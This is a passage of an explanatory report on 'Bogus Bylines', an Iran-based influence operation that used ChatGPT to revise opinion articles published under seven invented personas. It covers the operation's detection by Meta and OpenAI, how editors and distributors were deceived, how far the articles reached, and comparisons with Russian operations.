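Antoniuk reports that OpenAI's researchers found relatively few likes, views or replies. Iran Journal adds that most comments received only a handful of likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. Even these low counts therefore made the comments look more popular than they were.

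Fluent text did not attract readers by itself, as Nimmo had argued about earlier operations. Some outlets gave the placed articles more help by sharing them on their own social media pages, Iran Journal reports.

### How the operators reported their success

The operators also used ChatGPT to help write internal reports on their work. As a measure of the comments' success, these reports used views of the posts the operators commented under, rather than views of the comments themselves. OpenAI called this misleading, according to Iran Journal.

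Suppose Iran International posts a video on X that gets 500,000 views. The operators add 20 hostile replies, and each reply gets 40 views, for a total of 800. Some people probably see several of the replies, so the replies reach fewer than 800 people, possibly as few as 40. The operators' method would record 500,000 views, which is 625 times the number the replies received.

The video would have had about 500,000 views even if the operators had written nothing. Their figure mostly measures the popularity of Iran International, the broadcaster they were attacking, so they would appear more successful if its audience grew. They could also raise the figure by replying to more popular posts, without making their comments more convincing or easier to find.

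The exaggeration would be even greater if a report counted a video's views again for each reply. Twenty replies under a video with 500,000 views would count as 10 million views. It is not known whether the operators did this, but a reader who saw only the total would have had trouble noticing.

Views of the original post give a rough upper limit on how many times people could have seen the replies below it. Presenting that limit as the result overstates how often people saw them, because most people who see a popular post never read far into the replies.

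The Jerusalem Post quotes OpenAI as saying that Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark both used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies to exaggerate the operators' effectiveness". The Dark Clark operators went further, taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bogus Bylines' choice of measure could have been an honest mistake, since public view counts are easy to collect. Its known exaggeration concerns the comments and does not cast doubt on the placed articles, which OpenAI and reporters could find for themselves.

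Whoever received the reports may also have been deceived. A manager or client who saw 500,000 views listed beside a batch of comments would have had good reason to keep paying for more. This might help explain why the operators kept producing comments that hardly anyone noticed, even while they were getting articles into real publications.

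## March to October 2026: detection, account bans and the question of who was behind it

Meta and OpenAI each found part of the operation. Meta had come across the name Michael Harrison by March 2026. OpenAI had banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts by August but did not describe the operation publicly until 8 October. Editors kept publishing the personas' articles throughout this period.

### Meta's report in March

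Iran Journal reports that Harrison's name came up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign, but gives no further details. The campaign was probably one that Meta described in its half-yearly threat report, published on 11 March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers two Iranian networks, one that targeted Azerbaijan and another that mainly targeted Americans. The second is the likelier match for a persona called Michael Harrison because of its American focus. Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook Pages from this network. About 41,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and about 15 followed the Pages.

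Some of the network's personas had detailed backstories and AI-generated portraits. One claimed to be an American political scientist with a doctorate, and another an Albanian cartoonist. A larger group of simpler accounts liked, shared and commented on their posts to make them look popular. The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026) adds that some of the accounts posed as journalists. The network began on X in 2024 and spread to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, around the time of the first known Bogus Bylines article.

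Meta published its report in March 2026 but had removed the network in the last quarter of 2025, so its investigators may have known Harrison's name before the war began. Middle East Monitor published Harrison's article on Iranian public opinion in April 2026, the month after Meta's report.

Meta linked the network to individuals in Iran but did not name an organisation. In the same report, it attributed another network to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military and a third to Ruposters, a news aggregator in Moscow, so it probably lacked the evidence to name an organisation behind the Iranian network.

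Meta had not yet seen any significant new campaign about the war. David Agranovich, its director of global threat disruption, told reporters that people running influence operations often need time to change their message and build the infrastructure for it. The Bogus Bylines operators already had personas and published articles, which may help explain how their output rose so soon after the war started.

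### Who could have connected Harrison to the articles

Anyone reading Meta's account of the network in March would have had trouble making the connection, because it describes the personas by occupation and does not mention Harrison. The name may have been in the technical data that Meta publishes separately for security researchers, or in its archive of removed accounts, which only approved researchers can use. An editor who found it there would still have needed more than the name, because many real people are called Michael Harrison.

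Meta was better placed because Harrison's known account on a Meta platform was on Facebook, and Meta removed only eight Facebook accounts from the network that targeted Americans. If Harrison's was one of them, an investigator could have searched for the name elsewhere and found the persona's Medium page or articles. But Iran Journal's wording does not make clear whether Meta removed a Harrison account or came across the name another way.

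OpenAI could also have made the connection from its own records, since the operators had asked ChatGPT to write Harrison's biography. The two companies share leads. In the same March report, Meta describes telling OpenAI about a Russian network, which OpenAI then investigated and removed from its services. That network had shared opinion articles from real African news sites under false bylines, so Meta already knew the method. It is unclear whether a similar tip from Meta led OpenAI to Bogus Bylines.

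If Harrison did belong to the network that Meta removed, the seven fake journalists may have been one part of a larger operation. After the removal, the people behind the network tried to return with new accounts that did almost nothing but comment, including on protests inside Iran. The Bogus Bylines operators similarly wrote comments in bulk, in Persian as well as English, and used their own accounts to like them. However, many influence operations use such methods, and the operators could have changed contractors or shared personas with another group.

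### The August bans and the October disclosure

Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August, Mina reports. That month, Meta also disclosed another Iran-based network in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the network had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and that about 79,400 accounts followed its Instagram meme pages. The network's operators had also written to news outlets to propose working together on content, without success.

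No source puts Hoskins in this network, though the timing could suggest a link. The evidence points slightly against one. Meta found that the network's operators connected only through services in the United States and Canada, which helped hide their location, whereas Instagram listed Hoskins's account as based in Iran.

OpenAI had banned all the operation's ChatGPT accounts by August, according to Iran Journal. The news accounts do not explain how the company found them or when it banned the first one. The operators left OpenAI plenty of evidence by using ChatGPT for articles, pitches, comments and internal reports. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that using AI as a shortcut helped get the Russian operators in the same OpenAI report caught. The same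 may be true of the Iranian operators, whose articles had been getting past editors for a year.

OpenAI published its report on 8 October, more than five weeks after the end of August. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also gave information about the operation to what it called the relevant authorities. The public report did not identify any of the publications, according to Antoniuk, so reporters had to find the articles themselves.

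### Articles published after the bans

The latest article OpenAI found appeared in October, at least a month after the company had finished banning the accounts. The Port St. Joe Star also ran its Hoskins column after the bans, on 22 September, when Hoskins's Instagram profile was already gone.

The operators may have sent these articles out before the bans. Editors can hold an opinion piece for weeks, although commentary on a war usually goes out of date quickly. Distributors add further delay, and PeaceVoice distributed both the Hoskins column in the Florida paper and the Gonzalez article in CounterPunch.

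The October article has the latest date, but it could also be an older piece, perhaps from the spring, that a site reprinted without the operators doing anything.

The operators may instead have carried on without the banned accounts. They already had English drafts when they went to ChatGPT, and they could have polished them by hand, used another company's chatbot or opened new ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had not found. The people behind the network that Meta removed in 2025 quickly tried to come back, so it would not be surprising if these operators did too.

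The evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct. An editor's emails might, by showing when the article arrived and whether "Hoskins" or another persona was still writing in September. A ban took away the operators' access to ChatGPT, but they kept their email accounts, their published work and whatever trust they had built with editors.

### From a location to a culprit

The evidence that the operators worked from Iran is fairly strong, although the social media data are less precise than some coverage suggests. An Agence France-Presse report in Al-Monitor describes OpenAI's screenshots of two Hoskins accounts. Instagram placed one in Iran, but X's label for the other mentioned only an Android app from West Asia, which includes many countries. Both accounts appeared to be suspended by the time of the report, which would have made it hard for reporters to check the labels.

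OpenAI also thought the activity "appeared consistent with a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", according to NPR. This means the evidence fits a firm working for a paying client, but it may fit other explanations as well.

The news accounts do not give OpenAI's reasons for suspecting a firm. One may have been that the operation's internal reports exaggerated its results, since a contractor has to show a client good results. But employees of a government office also have to please their bosses. The Russian operators wrote exaggerated reports too, and OpenAI saw possible links between those operators and a named organisation. It named no firm or client for Bogus Bylines.

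If a firm did run the operation, finding it would still leave the question of who hired it. The client might be part of the Iranian government, a body close to it, or a private supporter. If the government paid for the articles, it would share responsibility for them even if none of its employees had written to an editor.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests official involvement. The articles and comments suited the government's wartime message, and the operators targeted Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the authorities had restricted internet access and that on 10 March a government spokesperson promised connections to "those who can carry our voice further". Articles under the seven names became more frequent that month. If the operators were still working online from inside Iran,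 the authorities may have permitted their access, or at least tolerated it.

This does not show that anyone in government hired them. Some Iranians find ways around internet restrictions, and the authorities could have given a connection to a sympathetic business without commissioning its work. Months before OpenAI's disclosure, Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group Witness described the same difficulty with social media accounts in general. She told Tuquero it was hard to know whether accounts using AI to spread the government's narratives belonged to genuine sympathisers or contracted operations.

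Researchers can sometimes link an operation to a particular Iranian body. In March, Linvill's colleagues at Clemson linked about 60 social media accounts to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the main force protecting Iran's government. Nobody has published comparable evidence about the Bogus Bylines operators.

Headlines often went further than the evidence. The Jerusalem Post wrote that "Iran made fake journalists", which most readers would take to mean the Iranian government. Agence France-Presse presented OpenAI's report as an example of how "state actors" exploit AI. Langmoen's headline used the vaguer "Iranian operatives", which still suggests government agents. i24NEWS was more careful and wrote "Iran-based network", which would be accurate whoever the client was. OpenAI may have added to the confusion with the heading "Iran: Operation 'Bogus Bylines'", in which "Iran" meant the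 place where the accounts originated.

NPR's report includes no response from the Iranian government, and the other news accounts do not appear to include one. A denial would not have ruled out government involvement, since officials could truthfully deny running the operation if they had paid someone else to do it.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI could compare the operators' requests and ChatGPT's replies with articles and comments that later appeared online. But its records would not show which emails the operators sent, how editors replied, who first drafted the articles or who paid for them, unless the operators mentioned these things to ChatGPT.

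Evidence from elsewhere supports only some of the company's findings.

| Finding | OpenAI's evidence | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The personas placed nearly 100 articles | Articles online under the seven names | Reporters from NBC News and other outlets found some of them |
| ChatGPT revised articles and wrote pitches | Requests and replies on its service | None reported |
| The operators worked from Iran | The accounts' apparent origin and requests in Persian | Instagram's location label for Hoskins, seen in OpenAI's screenshots |
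| The operators exaggerated the reach of their comments | Internal reports prepared with ChatGPT | None reported |
| A commercial firm ran the operation | Activity resembling a for-hire campaign | None reported |

Contracts, bank records or a witness would be the most direct way to identify a client. Technology companies cannot demand these, and Meta noted in its March report that governments have investigative powers it lacks. OpenAI's decision to pass on its information could therefore be important, although American or European investigators would struggle to use those powers against a firm inside Iran.

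The United States also has fewer people tracking foreign influence operations than it used to. Tuquero reports that by March 2026 the Trump administration had closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had monitored foreign propaganda.

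## October 2026: how the publishers were deceived and what they did next

Reporters have linked the personas to eleven outlets, where they found about a third of the articles OpenAI counted. The operators seem to have written to some editors directly. They also posted on a site that anyone can join, and sent columns to other editors through a distributor those editors already knew.

### Where the articles ran

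| Outlet | Persona | Known articles | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East Monitor | Hoskins, Harrison, Williams, Johnson | At least 21 | Removed articles and author pages; reviewing its procedures |
| Daily Kos (community section) | Hoskins | At least 2 | Removed posts; reviewing its procedures |
| LA Progressive | Gonzalez; byline of the other article unknown | 2 | None |
| Port St. Joe Star | Hoskins | 1 | Publisher explained how the column reached the paper |
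| CounterPunch | Gonzalez | 1 | None |
| Modern Diplomacy | Hoskins | 1 | None |
| International Policy Digest | Lamington | At least 1 | None |
| News Register | Gonzalez | At least 1 | None |
| Eurasia Review | Feusier | At least 1 | None |
| Common Dreams | Feusier | At least 1 | None |
| IA Forum | Feusier | At least 1 | None |

These figures add up to at least 33 appearances, including one Gonzalez article that ran in both LA Progressive and CounterPunch. The real number is probably higher, because The Jerusalem Post thought Feusier had published extensively and the table counts only one article at each of his three outlets. Even so, most of the nearly 100 articles that OpenAI counted have no publicly known outlet.

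The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. NPR credits NBC News with the count of 21 at Middle East Monitor. The Jerusalem Post found its examples by searching for the personas' names, which could also turn up a real person called Sophia Gonzalez. Such a mix-up is unlikely for the News Register article, because its headline about diplomacy as a weapon of war fits the campaign closely. It is a little more likely for Feusier's articles on American unemployment, although the name is rare.

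News accounts also disagree about how many outlets OpenAI counted. Iran Journal says about a dozen, and Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, says 12. Mina says more than a dozen. The Washington Post reported at least 20, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary published the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Сизов repeats that figure, but i24NEWS, which also relied on the Post, says more than a dozen. All these accounts trace their figures to OpenAI, so the disagreement does not come from reporters making their own counts.

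Syndication doesn't seem to account for the eight or more additional outlets in the higher count, because Radio Farda's 12 already includes outlets that republished articles, and Mina's figure covers articles "published or syndicated". Perhaps some reporters rounded OpenAI's figure down, or the company gave the Post a fuller count than it gave in the report. "More than a dozen" is the safest description, since it would be right whether the number was 13 or 20.

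Reporters' own list has 11 outlets, or 12 if it includes the website of PeaceVoice, the distributor. The higher count matches Radio Farda's figure but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has published OpenAI's list. Middle East Monitor is based in London, so the outlets were not all American, although Newsroom America's headline suggests they were.

Whichever count is right, the articles were unevenly spread. Middle East Monitor published at least a fifth of them. The other outlets averaged between six and seven articles each if there were 13 outlets in total, or about four each if there were 20.

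### Direct submission: Middle East Monitor

The operators probably submitted the articles to Middle East Monitor by email, since they used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors. Nobody has published the emails, and it is not known what the site's editors asked the four supposed authors, but any questions they asked did not reveal that the authors were invented.

The site's editors could have covered all 21 articles with only four checks by verifying each contributor before publishing their first article. Editors are less likely to question someone they have already published, so a missed check at the start probably mattered much more than anything they overlooked in the later articles.

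By the time NPR reported on the operation on 8 October, Middle East Monitor had taken down the personas' author pages. It did not answer NPR's request for comment, but it told the Washington Post that it had removed articles and was reviewing its procedures. According to Сизов, the site removed articles by the fake authors, while i24NEWS says it removed those identified as AI-generated. If i24NEWS is right, any article the operators wrote without AI could have stayed online under a false name.

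Removing the articles stops new readers from mistaking them for the work of real commentators, but it doesn't help people who have already read them unless the site also tells them what happened. Copies can survive elsewhere, as Harrison's article on Iranian public opinion did on the website QOSHE. Removal also makes it harder for outsiders to check the 21 articles for shared passages or sources.

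### Open posting: Daily Kos

Hoskins could post on Daily Kos without an editor's approval. Anyone can sign up to post in its community section, and according to a disclaimer there, staff do not review posts before publication. Daily Kos told NPR that this section is separate from its staff's reports.

The section's rules forbid "Pretending to be someone you're not," and Hoskins broke that rule with the first post. But Daily Kos could enforce it only after someone noticed, and the posts gave readers little reason for suspicion because left-leaning Americans who opposed the war were not unusual on the site.

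The posts were still online when NPR published its report. Daily Kos later told the Washington Post that it had removed them and was reviewing its procedures. The removal took place no later than 12 October, the date of Sizov's account of the Post's reporting.

Markos Moulitsas, who founded Daily Kos, told the Post that campaigns like this do great damage to the site. He said members were already accusing one another of being bots or fake accounts just for disagreeing, and that the discovery of an actual fake account would make this worse. These accusations also make enforcement harder, because if members mostly report people they disagree with, staff receive many false reports and may receive none about a persona whose views match the community's.

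Reviewing every post in advance might not have helped. Middle East Monitor apparently had editors who chose its opinion articles, yet it published far more of the personas' work than Daily Kos is known to have published. A moderator who checked Hoskins's posts for abuse or factual errors could have approved them all without learning who wrote them.

### A trusted distributor: PeaceVoice and the Port St. Joe Star

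The best-documented case is Hoskins's September column in the Port St. Joe Star, a small newspaper based in Gulf County, Florida, which has about 15,000 residents. After the column ran, the Washington Post asked the newspaper's publisher, David Adlerstein, how it had got there.

Adlerstein had received it from PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had been sending the paper material for years. The Star does not usually run PeaceVoice's columns, because its readers live in a strongly Republican part of the state. Adlerstein made an exception for this one because it seemed thought-provoking and did not attack Donald Trump harshly.

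Adlerstein considered whether the column suited the paper, and the column's restraint helped it get published. But Adlerstein told the Post that checking where it came from or who wrote it had seemed unnecessary because of the paper's relationship with PeaceVoice.

This was a reasonable way to run a small paper, since editors use distributors partly to avoid dealing with every writer themselves. The paper's long experience with PeaceVoice gave it good reason to trust the distributor, but that experience was evidence about Hoskins only if PeaceVoice had checked Hoskins. News accounts do not describe such a check. Mina reports that PeaceVoice told the Post it had been unaware of the deception.

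At least two personas got past PeaceVoice, which had also distributed the Gonzalez article that CounterPunch published in May. PeaceVoice's mistake was more harmful because it was a distributor, but if it had discovered either persona, it could have warned every editor on its mailing list.

Tom Hastings, PeaceVoice's founding director, said the organisation had strengthened its existing ban on AI after OpenAI contacted it. The reports do not give the date of that contact. OpenAI had finished its bans several weeks before the Star ran its column, so an early warning to PeaceVoice might have kept the column out of the paper. A warning sent only shortly before OpenAI's October report would have come too late.

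### Why a ban on AI text misses the problem

PeaceVoice already had a policy against AI when it distributed the two personas' work. A stricter policy may discourage honest contributors from using a chatbot and might catch a careless operator, but it does not establish that an article's named author exists.

If a real retired teacher in Ohio writes a column and asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar, the column may break the ban, depending on how the ban is worded, even though the byline is accurate. One of the operators could comply with the ban by writing a column without AI and submitting it under the invented name Ervin Hoskins.

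This is a realistic possibility, since Alice Donovan and the network that The Daily Beast exposed in 2020 both fooled editors before ChatGPT existed. The Bogus Bylines operators already had English drafts, so they might have been able to obey a ban by revising those drafts themselves.

Publishers may still want such bans for other reasons. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* describes an influx of AI-written pitches to editors, including those at science publications. Editors who receive many of these pitches have good reason to discourage them, but also have less time to find out who sent the other pitches.

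### Checks that might have caught the personas

A video call would have been the most direct test. The operators would have needed someone who looked like Hoskins's author photograph, spoke English as an American freelancer plausibly would, and could discuss the article. They might have found someone like that, particularly if they were a well-funded commercial firm. Software that changes a speaker's face and voice during a call could also have helped. But either method takes more effort than sending an email, and the operators would have had to repeat it for each persona and each outlet that asked for a call.

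Editors can learn something just by asking a writer to talk. Donovan never answered when CounterPunch's editors asked. That silence would not have proved that Donovan was fake, since a busy or nervous writer might also fail to answer, but it would have been a good reason to hold the next article.

The time an editor spends on calls depends mainly on whether they call writers before or after choosing which pitches to accept. Suppose a small site receives 100 pitches a month from unknown writers and accepts ten. If each call takes 20 minutes, including arranging it, calling all 100 writers would take more than 33 hours a month. Calling only the ten whose articles the site wants to publish would take about three hours and 20 minutes. That is still a burden for an editor who works alone, but each contributor needs only one call.

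Payment details are a weaker test for opinion articles. People in Iran would have found it hard to open a bank account in the name of Ervin Hoskins, and sanctions would have complicated payment to an Iranian account. But many opinion sites don't pay, as CounterPunch didn't for Donovan's articles, so they have no reason to ask for bank details. Where an outlet does pay, the operators could have declined the fee or used an accomplice's account. An unexplained mismatch between the byline and the account holder would at least have given the editor a reason to ask questions.

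Checking employment history would have worked better against the 2020 network, which used false jobs, than against Hoskins. The Hoskins biography named no employer, so an editor would have had to ask for one and then contact it through a number or address found independently. Earlier articles are no substitute for this check, because an editor who asked Middle East Monitor for a reference would have learned only that Hoskins had written for it.

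In a minute or two, an editor could have looked at Instagram's location label for Hoskins, if it was already visible, run the author photograph through OpenAI's image checker, or compared Gonzalez's claim to be an Iranian civilian with the biography below the article. But these clues depended on mistakes that more careful operators could avoid, and the image checker might not recognise a portrait made with another company's software.

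The distributor is usually best placed to check a syndicated columnist's identity. If PeaceVoice had called Hoskins, Adlerstein and its other clients would not have needed to. PeaceVoice could also have told its clients which authors it had spoken to, so that editors would know whether it was vouching for the writer as well as the article.

### The cost to real writers

Identity checks also affect honest writers. A student or someone returning to work may have no employment history to show. A writer with a poor internet connection may struggle with a video call, and an editor who expects Americans to sound a certain way could wrongly suspect an immigrant. Outlets that publish unknown writers exist partly to give such people a chance, and demanding a long professional record would exclude many of them.

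The risks are greater for people who need pseudonyms. An Iranian who writes against the government under a real name, whether from inside the country or from exile, could endanger relatives. Such writers may be unwilling to give their names even to a sympathetic editor, because a small website's email can be hacked and some of these outlets have little money for security.

Hiding a writer's name from readers is different from deceiving an editor, though. A publication can print an article under a disclosed pseudonym and keep the writer's identity private. Daily Kos's rule, as NPR quotes it, does not clearly prohibit this. Hoskins's byline was deceptive because it came with a false claim to be an American peace activist, which gave readers a reason to see the column as a fellow citizen's view.

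For most writers, a short conversation before the first article would be enough to make fake personas considerably harder to run, so editors don't need a copy of everyone's passport. When a call would be dangerous, an editor could accept an introduction from a trusted colleague instead. If neither is possible, the publication could still run a good argument without the biography, or tell readers that it has not confirmed who the author is. This would protect readers less than a proper check, but they would at least not be relying on unverified credentials.

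Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos have not said in detail what their reviews will change. Neither CounterPunch nor International Policy Digest is known to have responded publicly, although fake writers had fooled both before.

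## How far the operation reached and what ChatGPT added

OpenAI gave Bogus Bylines two ratings on the Breakout Scale, Category Four for the articles and Category Two for the comments, according to Bot Mutiny. The Jerusalem Post and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, mention only the Category Four rating. Both ratings matter because the same ChatGPT accounts produced the articles and the comments, with very different results.

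### Why the ratings differ

The comments are easier to rate. When OpenAI rated an earlier Iranian operation, whose X account had 157 followers in January 2025, it described Category Two as activity on multiple platforms with no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content. The Bogus Bylines comments fit that description, since they got only a handful of likes, many from the operation's own accounts. For a higher rating, people in Iran International's audience would have had to share the replies, not just have them appear under a popular post.

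Category Four requires mainstream media to carry an operation's material uncritically. Editors did run the articles uncritically, as ordinary opinion pieces, but it is debatable whether the outlets were mainstream. The Jerusalem Post calls them mainstream, while OpenAI, quoted by Johnson, describes them as "small to medium outlets, generally focused on international affairs". Middle East Monitor's regular readers look a lot like what Nimmo meant by a single community. The Daily Kos posts are an even weaker case for Category Four, because no editor chose them.

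The article in the Port St. Joe Star most clearly deserves a four, because the Star is a general newspaper and most of its readers would never have looked for an anti-war activist's opinions. But the article may have had one of the smallest audiences, since the paper serves a county of about 15,000 people.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the same scale for operations that misused its chatbot, Claude, and applies the category at least as generously. It gives a four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily through Radio Lengo Songo, a station created and funded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Local news outlets also carried the material. The Bogus Bylines operators had no station or newspaper of their own and had to persuade an outside editor each time, so their four seems fairly well justified.

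Anthropic's report says a French advertising agency called LKM Company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, roughly 90 times the Bogus Bylines total. Anthropic rated that operation Category Two. By contrast with Bogus Bylines, the agency published on its own sites and promoted the articles with its own fake accounts, and Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread further.

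Johnson attributes the high ratings in OpenAI's report to fact-checks and official denials. That explanation fits Dark Clark, the Russian operation in the same report, but no news account mentions a fact-check or denial of a Bogus Bylines article. The accounts also don't mention a politician or celebrity sharing one, as Ryan Fournier did with the 2020 network's content. Such a share could have justified a rating of five.

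### Followers and readers

One of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram in August 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, which does not name it. These figures date from two months before the newspaper's article, so they probably came from OpenAI rather than a reporter's own count. Mina confirms that some outlets promoted the articles on their social media accounts.

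The three figures total about 2.9 million, and The Jerusalem Post wrote that outlets had shared the articles "to millions of social media followers". But many people follow the same outlet on more than one network, and some accounts are abandoned or fake. Platforms also show a typical post to only some of an account's followers.

Suppose Facebook showed a post about one article to 5% of two million followers, or 100,000 people. If 1% of them clicked the link and half of those 1,000 visitors read to the end, the article would have 500 readers. These percentages are only for illustration, and a widely shared post could do many times better, but the number of readers is likely to be much closer to 500 than to two million.

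Quoting the outlet's followers as the articles' audience credits the operation with someone else's reach. The operators did something similar in their internal reports when they counted views of the posts they had commented under.

It is also unclear whether the 500 readers changed their minds. Someone who follows a site critical of Israel and clicks on a headline blaming Netanyahu for the war probably agreed with much of the article beforehand. The article might have made that reader more certain, given them an argument to repeat to friends, or had no effect. A Republican in Gulf County who read Hoskins on the cost of the war had more room to change their mind, but may have been less willing to.

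The news accounts give no page views for any of the articles, and they disagree about what drew little engagement. Johnson writes that the stories often drew few comments or social media reactions. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said this about the social media comments. Both statements could be true, but the second agrees with the other coverage, and Johnson may have applied a remark about the comments to the articles. Even if the articles drew little engagement, that would not show that few people read them, since most people who read a column leave no trace that an outsider can see.

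Even an established media organisation can draw a small audience. Anthropic traced some text that Claude had produced for Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state media group, to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, far more than Storm-2035's tweets typically got in 2025.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny, operations usually spread further when they got their material into genuine publications than when they relied on invented social media users. This is plausible, and the split within Bogus Bylines is an example of it. However, if OpenAI judged reach by the Breakout Scale, the finding is partly circular, because the scale gives a four to material that gets into mainstream media, however few people read it there.

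### Two Russian operations

In August 2026, six weeks before the Bogus Bylines disclosure, OpenAI described an operation built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from other publications, including one on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the institute, not for the articles, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian speakers. The posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI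 placed the operation at the low end of Category Three, which covers activity on multiple platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences.

OpenAI rated Dark Clark a five, the first time it has given that rating to an operation it disrupted. The episode behind the rating began with the fake email telling Peruvian schools to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR, a Polish report about one school's event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country. Dark Clark's operators also ran a research centre through an invented woman, Mia Clark. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles by paid researchers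 who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also spread fake audio clips, one of which led Bolivia's government to deny that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

It makes sense that OpenAI stopped short of rating Dark Clark a six, since a suggestion from one politician is not a policy response. The higher rating doesn't mean that more people saw Dark Clark's material than read the nearly 100 Bogus Bylines columns in small publications, which were rated a four, because a single politician's reaction can raise an operation to five.

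The Burke Institute's front was much more elaborate than the seven short biographies used in Bogus Bylines. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on its list, none of whom had heard of the institute. Yet Bogus Bylines got the higher rating. The institute's operators mostly tried to bring readers to their own site and channels, whereas Bogus Bylines placed its articles in outlets that already had readers.

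The ratings do not rise with the amount of text AI produced. LKM Company used Claude to write thousands of articles and got a Category Two rating. The Bogus Bylines operators got a two for the comments ChatGPT generated and a four for articles they had apparently drafted before ChatGPT revised them. Dark Clark, whose operators seldom used ChatGPT for campaign material, got a five. The Radio Lengo Songo operation used Claude heavily and still got a four, but it had a radio station. The comparison supports Nimmo's 2024 argument that distribution is the hard part, though these are a few cases that two companies chose to publish, so they can't establish a general rule.

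### Did the operators need ChatGPT?

Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that ChatGPT was more than a shortcut for the Iranian operators because it helped them produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago.

Some evidence supports this. Awkward prose was the main thing that had kept Sophie Mangal out of CounterPunch, and operations that don't polish their text still have this problem. An article on the Burke Institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI thinks the text was machine translated. An editor who found that phrase in a submission from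 a supposed American would have good reason to be suspicious, and ChatGPT could have removed it in seconds.

But other people had placed plenty of articles under false names before ChatGPT existed.

| Case | Personas | Articles found | Outlets | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Donovan | 1 | 28 | More than a dozen | 2016–2017 |
| Pro-Iranian letter writers described by FireEye | Several; no total published | No total published | Mostly small local outlets | From 2015; exposed in 2019 |
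| Network exposed by The Daily Beast | At least 19 | More than 90 | 46 | About a year, to July 2020 |
| Bogus Bylines | 7 | Nearly 100 | More than a dozen | 16 months, to October 2026 |

The 2020 network placed between seven and eight articles a month, compared with about six for Bogus Bylines. It also got into at least twice as many outlets, including the Washington Examiner and the South China Morning Post, which are much better known than any outlet Bogus Bylines reached. If ChatGPT had transformed this kind of work, one might expect Bogus Bylines to have done better on at least one of these measures.

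Bogus Bylines did publish more articles per persona than the 2020 network, about 14 compared with fewer than five. ChatGPT may have helped each fake writer produce more, but Donovan published 28 articles without a chatbot. A simpler explanation is that Middle East Monitor kept accepting articles from four of the personas, while the 2020 network averaged only two articles per outlet.

Linvill's claim was only about an Iranian operation, though, and nobody has established who ran the 2020 network. Its writers may have been fluent in English, or native speakers. Their success shows that a group could get past editors without a chatbot, but not that the Iranian operation could have.

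FireEye's letter writers are a closer match. They had letters published in American newspapers years before ChatGPT. If FireEye's tentative link to Iran was right, people working on Iran's behalf could already write publishable English. But a short letter to a local paper is easier to write than an 800-word column on diplomacy.

The operators' English drafts are another reason for doubt, since ChatGPT may only have polished articles that were already good enough to publish. OpenAI could test this by showing editors some of the drafts and the revised versions, unlabeled, and asking which they would have published.

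OpenAI describes a smaller role for AI than Linvill does. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wrote that Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Unlike Linvill, OpenAI has an obvious interest in not presenting its product as what made a propaganda campaign possible. But The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI also credited AI with giving such groups greater scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability. Brandt reached a similar view of the Burke Institute case, writing that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations.

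The table gives the numbers of personas, articles and outlets, but not what each operation cost, how many people worked on it or how many pitches editors rejected, so it would not show whether ChatGPT sped up the work. If a skilled editor needs three hours to revise an article for a particular outlet and write the pitch, and ChatGPT cuts that to half an hour, the operators would save 250 hours over 100 articles, about six weeks of full-time work for one person. If editors rejected four pitches for every one they accepted, and the operators prepared each pitch separately, the saving would be 1,250 hours, or more than seven months.

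Two operations that published the same number of articles could therefore have had very different budgets. For a commercial firm, that difference might determine whether the job was worth taking. ChatGPT probably made Bogus Bylines cheaper to run and its English more reliable, but there is much weaker evidence that the operation would have failed without it.

### Imitating a real person

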